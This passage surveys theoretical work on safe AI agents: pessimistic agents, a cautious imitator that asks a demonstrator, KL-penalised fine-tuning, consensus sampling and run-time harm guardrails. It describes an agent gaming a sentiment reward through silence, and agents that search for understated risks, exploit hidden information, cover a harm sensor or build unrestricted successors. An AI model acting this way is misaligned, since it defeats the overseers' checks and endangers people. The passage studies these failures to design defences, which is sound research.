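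The comparison with the mentor is also more lenient than it sounds, because it starts the mentor from the agent's present situation. If the agent has already locked itself behind the wrong door, the mentor could do no better from there, so the result still holds.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a stricter comparison, in which the agent and the mentor start in the same state and each faces the consequences of its own actions. If the mentor reaches a state called Heaven while the agent ends up in Hell, the agent's regret grows with every step. The paper proves that average regret per step still tends to zero, while the agent asks the mentor for help less and less often. The proof needs stronger assumptions, namely that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that the mentor's action in one state is nearly as good in similar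 states. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) also relies on this kind of generalisation. It avoids Bayesian methods because they are hard to compute, but says it is too early to abandon them.

The pessimistic agent is extremely hard to compute. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates the best pessimistic value to within a chosen error by listing every possible future up to a horizon. With two actions, two observations and two rewards, each step has eight possibilities. For γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps, so the algorithm would have to list about 10⁴¹⁴ futures for each hypothesis it consults. Cohen and Hutter offer the agent as an ideal that might inspire practical approximations. Cohen (2023) continues this work in his Oxford doctoral thesis, which also develops a faster type of Gaussian process, a statistical model that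 attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.

### A successor without the worst case

Ebtekar and Cohen criticise the 2020 agent for having no rate of convergence, for learning from only one mentor, and for a safety bound that depends on the complexity of the true environment. Their own agent maximises ordinary expected reward under Solomonoff's mixture. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses also allow a reward of −L, where L is large. An agent that has learned to expect rewards near 1 can gain little from an unprecedented event, which might bring a reward of −L. When the expected value of its best policy is −1 or less, the agent defers to a mentor.

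Suppose that each hypothesis has a copy in which the reward is −L forever after E, and that each copy has a thousandth of the original's weight. These fractions don't change before E happens, so the mixture gives this disaster a probability of at least 1/1,000 once E has occurred. The value after E is then at most

1 − (L + 1)/1,000

With L = 1,999 this is −1, low enough that the agent's own policy will not cause E. In general, L must be at least 2 to the power of K(E) + C, where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises E and C is a constant that depends on the programming language. The bound contains neither p₀ nor a failure probability. The 2020 proof relies on the copy of the true hypothesis, whose weight might fall, while the new proof adds up the weights of the copies of all hypotheses, which together keep a constant share of the total weight.

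The prior weight of the truth, p₀, still affects performance, but only through its logarithm. In expectation, the agent defers for safety on at most L × ln(1/p₀) / (1 − γ) steps. With L = 1,999, γ = 0.99 and p₀ = 1/1,000, the bound is about 1.4 million steps.

The agent also sometimes follows a randomly chosen mentor to learn. When acting alone at step t, it starts following a mentor with probability t^(−1/3) and continues for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. At step one million, with γ = 0.99, it has a 1% chance of starting to follow a mentor for 230 steps, so mentors still choose about 70% of the actions. This share tends to zero, but slowly.

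Ebtekar and Cohen use this schedule to bound the total squared shortfall against the best mentor by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of steps T. The 2020 paper has no finite-time result of this kind. With the numbers above, though, the bound is uninformative at any realistic time. Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the total can't exceed T anyway. Even with a single mentor, one term of the bound is about 1.1 × 10⁸ × T^(2/3), which is larger than T until roughly 10²⁴ steps have passed.

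The new agent is still uncomputable, and it still treats good and bad novelties alike. It may never reach an outcome that takes more skill than any mentor has. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, provided that someone can verify that they are safe. They also warn that the agent might build a successor that lacks its restrictions, and that a mentor who then takes over from the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

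## An imitator that acts only where plausible models agree

The pessimistic agent seeks reward, so it needs hypotheses about how the whole world responds to its actions. In 2022, Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that needs hypotheses only about the trusted person it copies, the demonstrator. The imitator acts alone to the extent that all plausible models of the demonstrator agree, and otherwise asks the demonstrator to choose. With high probability, it behaves more and more like the demonstrator and asks less and less often, but the proven rates are extremely slow when the true model has a small prior weight.

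One early mistake can lead an imitator into situations the demonstrator never faced, where it has no examples to follow. Earlier theory dealt with this by assuming that the environment restarts, as if a driver received a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a sales representative who emails clients, because nobody can restart a relationship with a real client or simulate one well enough to practise on. Their imitator therefore learns while it acts, and they make no assumptions about how the environment works.

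### The plausible set

Each hypothesis is now a model of the demonstrator that gives the probability of every action after every history. The imitator updates the models' weights by Bayes' rule, but only on steps when the demonstrator chooses the action, because its own actions provide no evidence about the demonstrator.

At each step the imitator ranks the models by posterior weight, so that w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ and so on. It keeps the model ranked n if

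wₙ ≥ α × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The designers choose the cutoff α, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose α = 0.05 and four models have weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. The second model has a third of the combined weight of the top two, and the third has about 8% of the combined weight of the top three, so both stay. The fourth has 2% of the total, which is below α, so it drops out.

The top model always passes, so the set is never empty. The set also has at most 1/α members, even if the class is infinite. This is because the model ranked n weighs no more than any model above it, so it has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the top n and can pass only if 1/n is at least α.

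Every model with a weight of at least α passes, because the sum in brackets never exceeds 1. The true model is therefore in the set whenever its weight pₜ is at least α. By the floor on the truth's weight, with δ = α/p₀, the chance that pₜ ever falls below α is at most α/p₀. This gives the theorem on which the imitator's other guarantees rest:

P(the true model is in the plausible set at every step) ≥ 1 − α/p₀

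The floor applies even though the imitator uses the weights to decide when to ask the demonstrator, because only the demonstrator's actions change the weights, and those actions come from the true model.

If p₀ is 1/1,000 and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, α must be 10⁻⁵, and the set may contain up to 100,000 models. The designers have to estimate p₀ to choose α, and Cohen and colleagues say they can't offer general guidance because it depends on the prior. If α is above p₀, the theorem guarantees nothing. For instance, with a million equally weighted models and α = 10⁻³, the set would contain 1,000 models chosen by an arbitrary tie-break and would probably omit the true one.

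### Taking the lowest probability

For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it, and takes the action with that probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the demonstrator is an engineer who pulls either the left or the right lever each day. The imitator has two models of her, each with weight 0.5, and α is 0.01.

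| | Left lever | Right lever |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lowest | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The imitator pulls the left lever with probability 0.6, pulls the right lever with probability 0.1, and asks the engineer with probability 0.3. If A is true, the imitator or the engineer pulls the left lever with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87 and the right lever with probability 0.13. The right lever is therefore 1.3 times as likely to be pulled as it would be if the engineer always chose.

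In general, let θ be the probability of asking. While the true model is plausible, the lowest probability any plausible model assigns to an action is at most the demonstrator's own, and asking adds θ times the demonstrator's probability. So every action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator, and an action the demonstrator would never take has probability zero.

If A is true, each answer from the engineer adds on average about 0.23 to the logarithm of the odds on A. Model B leaves the set when those odds pass 99, which takes about 20 answers, or 68 days. After that the imitator copies A exactly and never asks again. But even if A is true, it could leave the set first if the engineer happened to choose the right lever often enough in her first few answers. The imitator would then copy B forever, because the weights can't change without new answers. The theorem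 limits the chance of this to 0.01/0.5, or 2%.

### How often the imitator asks

Let θₜ be the probability of asking at step t, and |A| the number of available actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that

E[θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + …] ≤ S, where S = |A| × (24/p₀ + 12) / α³

The sum of θₜ³ over all time is finite, so θₜ, the probability that the imitator asks a question at step t, tends to zero. The total number of questions can still be infinite. If θₜ were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

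The proof builds on Poland and Hutter's work on forecasting with the single most probable hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues instead take the posterior-weighted average of the n most probable models and show that its total expected squared error is at most 6/p₀ + 3. They then recover the n-th model's prediction by comparing the average of the top n with the average of the top n − 1. A plausible model makes up at least a share α of the first average, so its error is at most on the order of 1/α times the errors of the averages. Squaring this gives a factor of 1/α², and summing over at most 1/α plausible models gives 1/α³. The imitator observes the demonstrator act only with probability θₜ, and this extra factor of θₜ turns a bound on squares into a bound on cubes.

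α must be smaller than p₀ for the truth to stay plausible. If α = δ × p₀, then S is roughly 24|A| / (δ³ × p₀⁴), so halving the prior weight of the truth multiplies the bound by 16. The mixture's total forecasting error grows only with ln(1/p₀). With two actions, p₀ = 1/1,000 and δ = 0.01, S is about 5 × 10¹⁹. Each θₜ³ is at most 1, so the bound holds trivially for the first 5 × 10¹⁹ steps. Cohen and colleagues find the dependence on p₀ disappointing and don't know whether it can be improved.

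They suggest letting the demonstrator choose every action for the first N steps, then treating the resulting weights as the new prior. How much this helps depends on how the models differ. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted models. If each demonstrator action rules out half of the remaining false models, the true model's weight rises from 0.001 to about a half in ten steps, which reduces the fourth-power term by a factor of about 6 × 10¹⁰. If instead each false model disagrees with the true model on only one step, a different one for each model, ten steps raise the weight only to 1/990.

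### What happens to unlikely events

The remaining theorems compare the imitator with the demonstrator in histories where the true model is always plausible. In those histories, the probabilities with which the imitator acts alone fall short of the demonstrator's by θₜ in total. The bound on asking is therefore also a bound on error. If eₜ is the sum of these shortfalls over all actions at step t, then

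E[e₁³ + e₂³ + e₃³ + … | the true model is always plausible] ≤ S / (1 − α/p₀)

Small errors in the long run don't guarantee that events unfold as they would have under the demonstrator, since an early error can change everything that follows. Cohen and colleagues therefore also compare whole histories. This comparison requires the environment and the demonstrator to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. A client who treats a machine's emails differently from a person's would violate this condition. If it holds, the relative entropy of the imitator's histories from the demonstrator's over the first t steps is at most

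S^(1/3) × t^(2/3) / (1 − α/p₀)² − ln(1 − α/p₀)

where both distributions again assume that the true model stays plausible. The bound grows more slowly than t, so the average per step tends to zero. The direction of the comparison is favourable for safety, because this relative entropy is large when the imitator does things that the demonstrator would hardly ever do. In the lever example, though, S is 1.2 × 10⁸, and the bound stays above one nat per step for about 135 million steps. A θ of 1, the highest possible, would allow no more than that.

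Cohen and colleagues call their last theorem "Preserving Unlikeliness". Let B be a bad event within the first t steps, and b its probability if the demonstrator chose every action. The probability that B happens under the imitator while the true model stays plausible is at most

t²S / (27 × [ln z − ln ln(1 + z)]³), where z = (t²S / 27b)^(1/3)

To cover all histories, we add α/p₀, the chance that the true model ever drops out. As b approaches zero, z grows without limit and the bound approaches zero.

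The proof multiplies the factors of 1 + θₜ. In the lever example with A true, the engineer would pull the right lever on all of the first ten days with probability 10⁻¹⁰. The imitator can make this at most 1.3¹⁰, or about 14, times as likely while A stays plausible. If θ stayed at 0.3 for 1,000 days, the factor would be about 10¹¹⁴, so the result depends on θ shrinking. But the theorem about asking bounds only an average over histories, and a rare disaster might occur in exactly the histories where the imitator asks for unusually long. To allow for this, the bound decreases only with the cube of the logarithm of 1/b, a polylogarithmic rate.

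This guarantee is very weak. In the lever example, guaranteeing a probability of at most 1% over 1,000 days would require the event's probability under the engineer to be below about 10^(−99,000). Squaring that probability would reduce the bound only by a factor of about eight. The guarantee is much more useful for events that the demonstrator would never cause. If b is exactly zero, the imitator can cause B only after the true model has dropped out of the plausible set, so the probability is at most α/p₀ over any length of time.

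Cohen and colleagues justify a result about very rare events by arguing that there may be no limit to how bad an event can be. They consider a rise in an event's probability from one in a billion to 1% much more worrying than a rise from 1% to 2%, because people already take care to keep the most devastating events very unlikely. Earlier theory of imitation assumed a maximum possible loss, so it couldn't account for this.

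All these results require the class to contain the true model, and Cohen and colleagues accept that no computational model will match a real demonstrator exactly. They think it plausible that the imitator would cause a bad event only rarely if the best approximation in the class does so only rarely, but they don't prove it.

### A travel agency with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the imitator with a simulated travel agency, where the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients. At each step, the first client asks for a recommendation with probability 1/4, the second and third with probability 1/16 each, and otherwise nobody asks. A recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and each choice, the demonstrator says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A model therefore consists of twelve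 probabilities, each with three possible values, so there are 3¹² (531,441) models.

The clients leave if they notice that somebody is choosing differently. Each client compares how likely the recommendations so far are under the right probabilities and under every alternative, and quits if any alternative makes them more than 100 times as likely as the right probabilities do. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin star quits after a single "no".

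With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator ran for 32,768 steps with each of 20 random seeds. It asked the demonstrator an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run, and no client quit. A client needs a recommendation on about 12,300 of the steps, so the imitator handled about 96% of the requests without asking. At step 1,000 of one run, it was still cautious. The plausible models gave one combination of choices for the second client probabilities from 1/9 to 4/9. The true model gave it 2/9, but the imitator chose it without asking with probability only 1/9.

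The theoretical constant S is far larger than anything in these runs. With 17 actions (the 16 combinations and doing nothing) and equal prior weights on the models, S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. It bounds the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking. A cubed probability is never larger than the probability itself, so this sum was on average at most about 487 over these steps. S also implies a bound of S^(1/3) × T^(2/3) on the expected number of questions in T steps, which is about 6 × 10¹⁹ for the 32,768 steps of this experiment.

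The gap is partly due to the easy task. The class contains the true model, each client's preferences never change, and every answer helps to distinguish the models, whereas the theorem also covers classes in which the differences between models rarely show. The choice of α is also extremely cautious. It limits the chance of ever losing the true model to about five in a billion, and a larger α would make S much smaller. No clients were lost, which is encouraging, but 60 clients across 20 runs are too few to rule out a loss rate of a few percent.

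### Why an averaged imitator protects less

Developers of language models often use an imitator to restrain a system that seeks reward. They train a model to predict human text, then train it further by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, called the base policy. The penalty is the relative entropy of the new policy from the base policy, and it is meant to prevent extreme behaviour when the reward doesn't quite measure what the developers want. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this restraint is unreliable when the base policy is a Bayesian mixture, which averages the models of the demonstrator instead of taking their lowest probabilities.

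A mixture can predict a demonstrator well and still assign positive probability to actions the demonstrator would never take. Suppose the engineer never presses the red button, but the mixture gives a press probability 0.005 because some models in which she does press it still have posterior weight. The mixture's prediction error is only about 0.005 nats. An agent that behaves exactly like the mixture incurs no penalty, yet it presses the button on one day in 200.

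An agent that seeks reward can deliberately exploit such small probabilities. The proof uses altered copies of hypotheses, as in the pessimistic agent's safety theorem, but here the copies make the system less safe. For every model of the demonstrator, there is a copy that behaves identically until an unprecedented event E happens, and then pursues the reward almost as well as possible. The copy's program is Δ bits longer than the original's, and the extra bits describe the reward, the event and a number computed from the history. The copy has at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight and keeps this share until E.

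Once E happens, the mixture therefore gives the reward-seeking policy a weight of at least 2^(−Δ). If an agent waits for E and then adopts this policy, its total relative entropy from the mixture is at most Δ bits, however long it continues. If Δ is 20, this bound is about 14 nats. Sampling actions from the mixture would produce this behaviour only about once in a million attempts, but the agent can choose it every time.

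More training data helps very little, because all the copies fit it as well as the originals do. More data does raise Δ, because the events that remain unprecedented are more complex. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

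They also tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy. The agent's relative entropy from the base policy was limited to a total of either 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used most of the allowed relative entropy, and later ones added almost none. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

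With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base policy would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps responding to a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from the model of human behaviour. When another language model compared transcripts, it chose the original model's over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian mixture, and the theorem concerns policies that are simple because they maximise reward, while silence is simple for other reasons.

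The 2022 imitator avoids the problem. As long as the true model is plausible, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take an action by itself. Lower base probabilities mean a larger penalty, so a policy's relative entropy from this imitator is at least as large as from the demonstrator. An agent that stays within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. If the engineer would never press the button, the imitator's probability of pressing it by itself is zero, and the penalty is infinite for any policy that might press it.

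The agent must be able to decline to act, because the plausible models may agree on so little that no policy is close to the lowest probabilities they assign. Nobody has a practical approximation of this imitator for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step toward one, but where a catastrophe is possible, they wouldn't rely on an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities.

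### Agreement without a posterior

The later paper *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies a similar rule to a fixed collection of k models and needs no prior. It assumes that at least s of the models are safe, but the safe ones need not be identified. The algorithm draws a candidate output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k. After R failed attempts, it abstains. The risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

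With s = 1 and R = 1, each output appears with the lowest probability that any model gives it. This is the imitator's rule, with abstention in place of a question. Given the two models of the engineer, it would pull the left lever with probability 0.6, pull the right lever with probability 0.1 and abstain with probability 0.3. The guarantee depends on the number of safe models rather than on the prior weight of a true one, but it covers one prompt at a time, so risk can accumulate over repeated use.

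Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return a compromised picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. They describe this as a sanity check because the hostile source did not disguise its probabilities.

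Even harmless language models may rarely give similar probabilities to the same long text, in which case the algorithm would almost always abstain on long texts. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises the frequent abstentions and proposes a variant that always produces an output eventually. The variant tries to exclude unsafe models from the group, so unlike the original algorithm, it relies on telling safe models from unsafe ones.

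## A bound on the probability of harm for screening an agent's actions

The imitator is meant to be safe because it copies a trusted person. Bengio and colleagues instead let an untrusted agent propose any action and screen each proposal before it goes ahead. They reuse the imitator's plausible set, but fill it with hypotheses about the world, and find the highest probability of harm that any of these hypotheses gives to the proposed action. With high probability, this figure is never below the true probability of harm, at any step or for any proposal. (Bengio and colleagues published the final version at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.)

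In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues for checking every action at run time. Developers currently test AI systems on a sample of cases before release. These tests can reveal dangerous behaviour, but a system that passes may still be dangerous, because the tests may have missed the relevant cases or the system may have recognised that it was being tested. A run-time check examines each action the agent proposes, in the situation where it proposes it.

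### One proposal and three hypotheses

Suppose an agent asks to run a machine at double speed. The learner has three hypotheses about the machine, called Sound, Worn and Cracked. Their posterior weights given the data so far are listed below. Harm means the machine injures somebody.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
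| Worn | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| Cracked | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.006 |

The mixture's estimate of harm is the sum of the products, 0.0087. A guardrail that compared this estimate with a threshold of C = 0.05 would let the machine run, even though the run has a 0.6 probability of injuring somebody if Cracked is true.

### The weak bound

With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight pₜ of the true hypothesis never falls below δ × p₀. Suppose that this floor holds, and write r(h) for the probability of harm that hypothesis h gives to the proposed action, and r* for the probability under the true hypothesis. Then

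r* = (pₜ × r*) / pₜ ≤ (pₜ × r*) / (δ × p₀)

The learner can't calculate pₜ × r*, because it doesn't know which hypothesis is true. But pₜ × r* is one of the products in the table's last column, so it is at most the largest of them:

r* ≤ max [w(h | data) × r(h)] / (δ × p₀), taking the maximum over all hypotheses

If each of the three hypotheses has a prior weight of 1/3 and δ is 0.1, the denominator is 0.033. The largest product is 0.006, so the true probability of harm is at most 0.18. Dividing the mixture's whole estimate by the same denominator also gives a valid bound, but a higher one of 0.26.

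### The strong bound

Dividing by δ × p₀ is costly, and the plausible set makes it unnecessary. If the cutoff α is below δ × p₀, the true hypothesis is in the plausible set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, by the argument that Cohen and colleagues used for the imitator. Whenever it is in the set, its probability of harm can't exceed the highest one in the set:

r* ≤ max r(h), taking the maximum over the plausible set

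With α = 0.03, Worn stays in the set because it has 9% of the combined weight of the top two hypotheses, and Cracked drops out because it has only 1% of the combined weight of all three. The bound is therefore 0.02, and the guardrail with C = 0.05 lets the machine run.

This ignores the only hypothesis that predicts serious danger, on statistical grounds. If Cracked is true, the chance that its weight would ever fall from 0.33 to 0.01 is at most 3%. That bound holds whether or not the prior was sensible, unlike the learner's own estimate of a 1% chance that Cracked is true, which is only as good as the prior.

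The designers' choice of δ determines which hypotheses count. The table below keeps the three weights fixed and sets α just below δ/3.

| δ | Hypotheses consulted | Strong bound | Weak bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Sound | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | Sound, Worn | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 0.02 | all three | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | all three | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The strong bound jumps when another hypothesis enters the set. The weak bound grows steadily as δ shrinks and eventually passes 1, which makes it useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

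Now suppose the learner started with 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses and the data have ruled out 997 of them. The other three are Sound, Worn and Cracked, with the same posterior weights as before. But p₀ is now 0.001, so with δ = 0.1 the cutoff α must be below 0.0001. Cracked returns to the plausible set, and the strong bound rises from 0.02 to 0.6. The weak bound rises to 60.

Refuted hypotheses affect the verdict on the machine because more rivals mean more chances for one of them to outperform the truth by luck. With 999 rivals, Sound could easily be a lucky one. Cracked has lost 97% of its prior weight in the small class, but in the large class its posterior weight is ten times its prior weight, so there is no statistical reason to ignore it there.

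Bengio and colleagues recommend the strong bound, which is usually far lower. It isn't always lower, because each hypothesis in the plausible set is compared only with those ranked above it, so the set can include some with weights below α. Both bounds hold in the histories where the floor holds, so a guardrail can use whichever is lower without extra risk. It could also use every hypothesis whose weight is at least δ × p₀. These always include the true hypothesis when the floor holds, and the resulting bound is never higher than either of the others. If no hypothesis has that much weight, the floor has failed and the guardrail should reject everything.

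The strong bound is harder to compute than the weak one, which requires a search for a single hypothesis with a large product. For the strong bound, the guardrail must also compute the combined weight of all hypotheses ranked above Cracked to decide whether Cracked belongs to the plausible set. Bengio and colleagues expect the set to be much harder to approximate than the posterior alone.

### What "for all times and all contexts" adds

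Both bounds hold simultaneously for all times and contexts with probability at least 1 − δ. A context includes the proposed action and the situation in which the agent proposes it.

The guarantee covers all contexts because whether a hypothesis is in the plausible set depends only on the data, not on the proposed action. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the guardrail uses it to evaluate every possible action, including actions nobody has tried.

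This protects the guardrail against an agent that keeps proposing actions until one gets through. Suppose a different guardrail estimated the risk of each action separately, with an independent 5% chance of badly understating it. An agent that submitted 100 proposals would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one badly understated risk. Even an agent that isn't malicious will tend to find these mistakes if it searches for rewarding actions that pass the check. A guardrail that uses the plausible set makes no such mistakes unless the true hypothesis has dropped out of the set.

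The guarantee also needs no correction for the number of hypotheses in the set. *CIVeX* (2026) uses similar reasoning to check the actions of language-model agents. It considers several candidate causal diagrams, assumes that one of them is correct, and allows an action only if it looks beneficial under every diagram. For each diagram, it calculates a lower confidence bound on the benefit, with a chosen error rate. A harmful action can pass only if the bound for the correct diagram is wrong, so the error rate stays the same however many diagrams there are. The error rate would need a correction if an action could pass by looking beneficial under any single diagram.

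*CIVeX* warns that its error rate limits the probability of executing a harmful action, not the share of executed actions that are harmful. The same is true of δ. Suppose Cracked is true and a guardrail with C = 0.05 blocks double speed for as long as Cracked is in the plausible set. The machine then runs at double speed only in histories where Cracked has dropped out, and each of those runs has a 60% chance of injuring somebody. The theorem makes such histories rare but doesn't reduce the risk of injury in each run.

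All of this assumes exact calculations. If a neural network estimates the bound, it will make errors that depend on the action, and a search can exploit them. Bengio lists this as an open problem.

### Harm over many steps

Even a guardrail that never understates the risk allows a little of it at each step. Suppose it allows an action only if the strong bound is at most C. Harm can then follow an allowed action only if the true hypothesis has dropped out of the plausible set or if an action with a true harm probability of at most C turns out badly. The true hypothesis drops out at some point with probability at most δ. The probability that an action with a risk of at most C turns out badly is at most C at each step, so it is at most T × C over T steps. Therefore

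P(any harm from an allowed action in T steps) ≤ δ + T × C

With δ = 0.01, C = 10⁻⁴ and T = 1,000, the bound is δ + TC = 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11. The steps needn't be independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The failure probability δ appears only once because the bound on harm holds at all times simultaneously.

A threshold that looks strict for a single action can still allow a high total risk over many actions. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if every action has a harm probability of 0.1, the probability of harm within 25 steps is about 93%. To keep the total risk at 1% over 1,000 steps, designers could choose δ = 0.005 and C = 5 × 10⁻⁶. Over a million steps, C would have to be 5 × 10⁻⁹. Running the machine at double speed would be rejected at either threshold, since its harm probability is 0.001 even under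 Sound.

A fixed threshold wastes some of this allowance, because most actions may have bounds far below C. The guardrail could instead add up the bounds of the actions it has allowed and stop when the next one would take the total above 0.1. By the same argument, the probability of harm is at most 0.11 when δ = 0.01, however many steps the agent takes. If a typical action has a bound of 10⁻⁶, the agent can take 100,000 such actions instead of 1,000.

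*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) also divides a total allowance among steps, but it limits the probability that a detector misses a violation. For an episode of H steps, it sets the detector's threshold so that this probability is at most δ/H, which keeps the expected share of unsafe episodes at or below δ. The method requires a set of known violations to calibrate the detector, but no prior over hypotheses. New violations must be statistically interchangeable with the known ones, which is hard to ensure when an agent can look for new kinds of violation. Calibration can also require a lot of data. With δ = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the allowed miss rate is one in 100,000, and certifying a rate that low takes about 100,000 examples even if the detector catches them all. Bengio and colleagues don't need the interchangeability condition, but they do need a prior that gives weight to the true hypothesis.

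The bound δ + T × C is valid only if the agent has no relevant information that the guardrail lacks. Suppose the machine develops a fault on one day in 20,000, and running it that day is certain to injure somebody. If the guardrail can't see the fault, the true hypothesis gives each run a harm probability of 0.00005, which is below C = 10⁻⁴. An agent that can see the fault could wait for a faulty day, propose a run and get permission. To prevent this, the context has to include everything relevant that the agent observes.

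The bound also leaves out harm that happens after the guardrail has rejected every option. An agent that stokes a boiler might take 100 harmless steps and reach a pressure at which the boiler will burst whatever the agent does next. Designers can address this by counting an action as harmful if it leaves no safe option, but the hypotheses then have to predict much further ahead.

### The bound for i.i.d. data

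For i.i.d. data, Bengio and colleagues prove a bound that contains neither δ nor p₀. The guardrail finds the hypothesis h̃ with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm, and uses r(h̃) as its estimate. In the example h̃ is Cracked, so the estimate is 0.6 whether the learner started with three hypotheses or 1,000.

The proof takes one line once the true hypothesis has the largest posterior weight:

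pₜ × r(h̃) ≥ w(h̃ | data) × r(h̃) ≥ pₜ × r*

The left inequality holds because no hypothesis has more posterior weight than the true one, and the right one holds because h̃ has the largest product. Dividing by pₜ gives r(h̃) ≥ r*. By Doob's theorem, if the data are i.i.d., the true hypothesis eventually has the largest posterior weight and keeps it, and from then on the bound holds for every context.

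Until that unknown time, the estimate can be far too low. Suppose Cracked is true, but a run of misleading data has left it with a weight of 0.001 and Sound with a weight of 0.999. Sound then has the larger product, so the guardrail estimates the risk as 0.001 when it is 0.6. The dependent-data bounds apply from the first step, but they can fail with probability δ at any time.

With enough i.i.d. data, the estimate also stops being too cautious. If Sound is true, its product approaches 0.001. Once the weight of Cracked falls below about 0.0017 and that of Worn below 0.05, Sound has the largest product and the estimate is exactly right. The strong dependent-data bound improves in this way only if the data reduce the weights of the dangerous hypotheses below α, which is not guaranteed.

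The i.i.d. theorem also requires that no two hypotheses give the same distribution of observations, which excludes the case that matters most to a guardrail. Suppose Fire, the true hypothesis about the red button, has a prior weight of 0.001, and Dud has a prior weight of 0.999. If nobody ever presses the button, both hypotheses predict the same data. The product of weight and harm probability is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 for Fire and 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.01, for Dud. The i.i.d. rule therefore uses Dud's harm probability of 0.01, however many gauge readings arrive. The dependent-data theorem allows hypotheses that predict the same observations, and with α below δ × 0.001 it guarantees that Fire probably stays in the plausible set.

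A guardrail would rarely have i.i.d. data. Bengio and colleagues suggest collecting some by running one fixed policy many times and sampling randomly from the results. But such data cover only what happens under that policy, and once the guardrail starts rejecting actions, it changes which observations the learner receives.

### When somebody tampers with the record of harm

Hypotheses that agree about the data can also define harm differently. Suppose a sensor above the machine records injuries, and an agent could cover it. Under the hypothesis Occurred, harm means that somebody is injured, while under Recorded it means that the sensor records an injury. Bengio and colleagues use such a pair to study agents that might avoid the guardrail by corrupting its source of information.

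While the sensor works, the log records every injury and nothing else, so Occurred and Recorded give every observation the same probability. If their prior weights are 0.02 and 0.04, their odds stay at one to two. Even years of accurate records therefore provide no evidence that harm means injuries rather than log entries.

Suppose the agent covers the sensor and runs the machine at double speed, and that each run has a 60% chance of injuring somebody. The covered sensor records "no injury" every time. Under Recorded, which takes the cover into account, each such entry has a probability of about 1. Under Occurred, the record should show the injuries, so each entry has a probability of only 0.4. The odds against Occurred rise from 2:1 to 5:1 after one run and to about 19,000:1 after ten. Occurred would have counted against further runs, but it has lost nearly all its weight. The floor doesn't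 apply to it, because it no longer describes how the data arise.

The guardrail therefore has to stop the first instance of tampering. Until then, both hypotheses correctly describe the data, so the supermartingale argument applies to both. The ratio of their posterior weights is constant, so if one hypothesis's weight stays at or above δ times its prior value, so does the other's. A single failure probability therefore applies to both, provided that α is below δ times the smaller prior weight. With δ = 0.05 and a smaller prior weight of 0.02, α must be below 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001.

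The guardrail then evaluates the proposed action under both hypotheses. If the agent proposes to cover the sensor and run the machine, Recorded may predict almost no harm, but Occurred gives a probability of harm of at least 0.6, so the guardrail rejects the plan. Bengio and colleagues also want Occurred to count tampering itself as harm. Otherwise an agent could get permission to cover the sensor as a separate, apparently harmless step and wait for the record to mislead the learner.

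Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has a similar reason not to seize the keyboard that controls its reward, because it also consults hypotheses that differ only after an intervention. In both cases the designers must give the right interpretation enough prior weight, since the data can't supply that weight. An absurd interpretation, such as one that also counts any use of the machine on a Sunday as harm, gets the same protection if it has enough prior weight.

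### LawZero's guardrail of 2026

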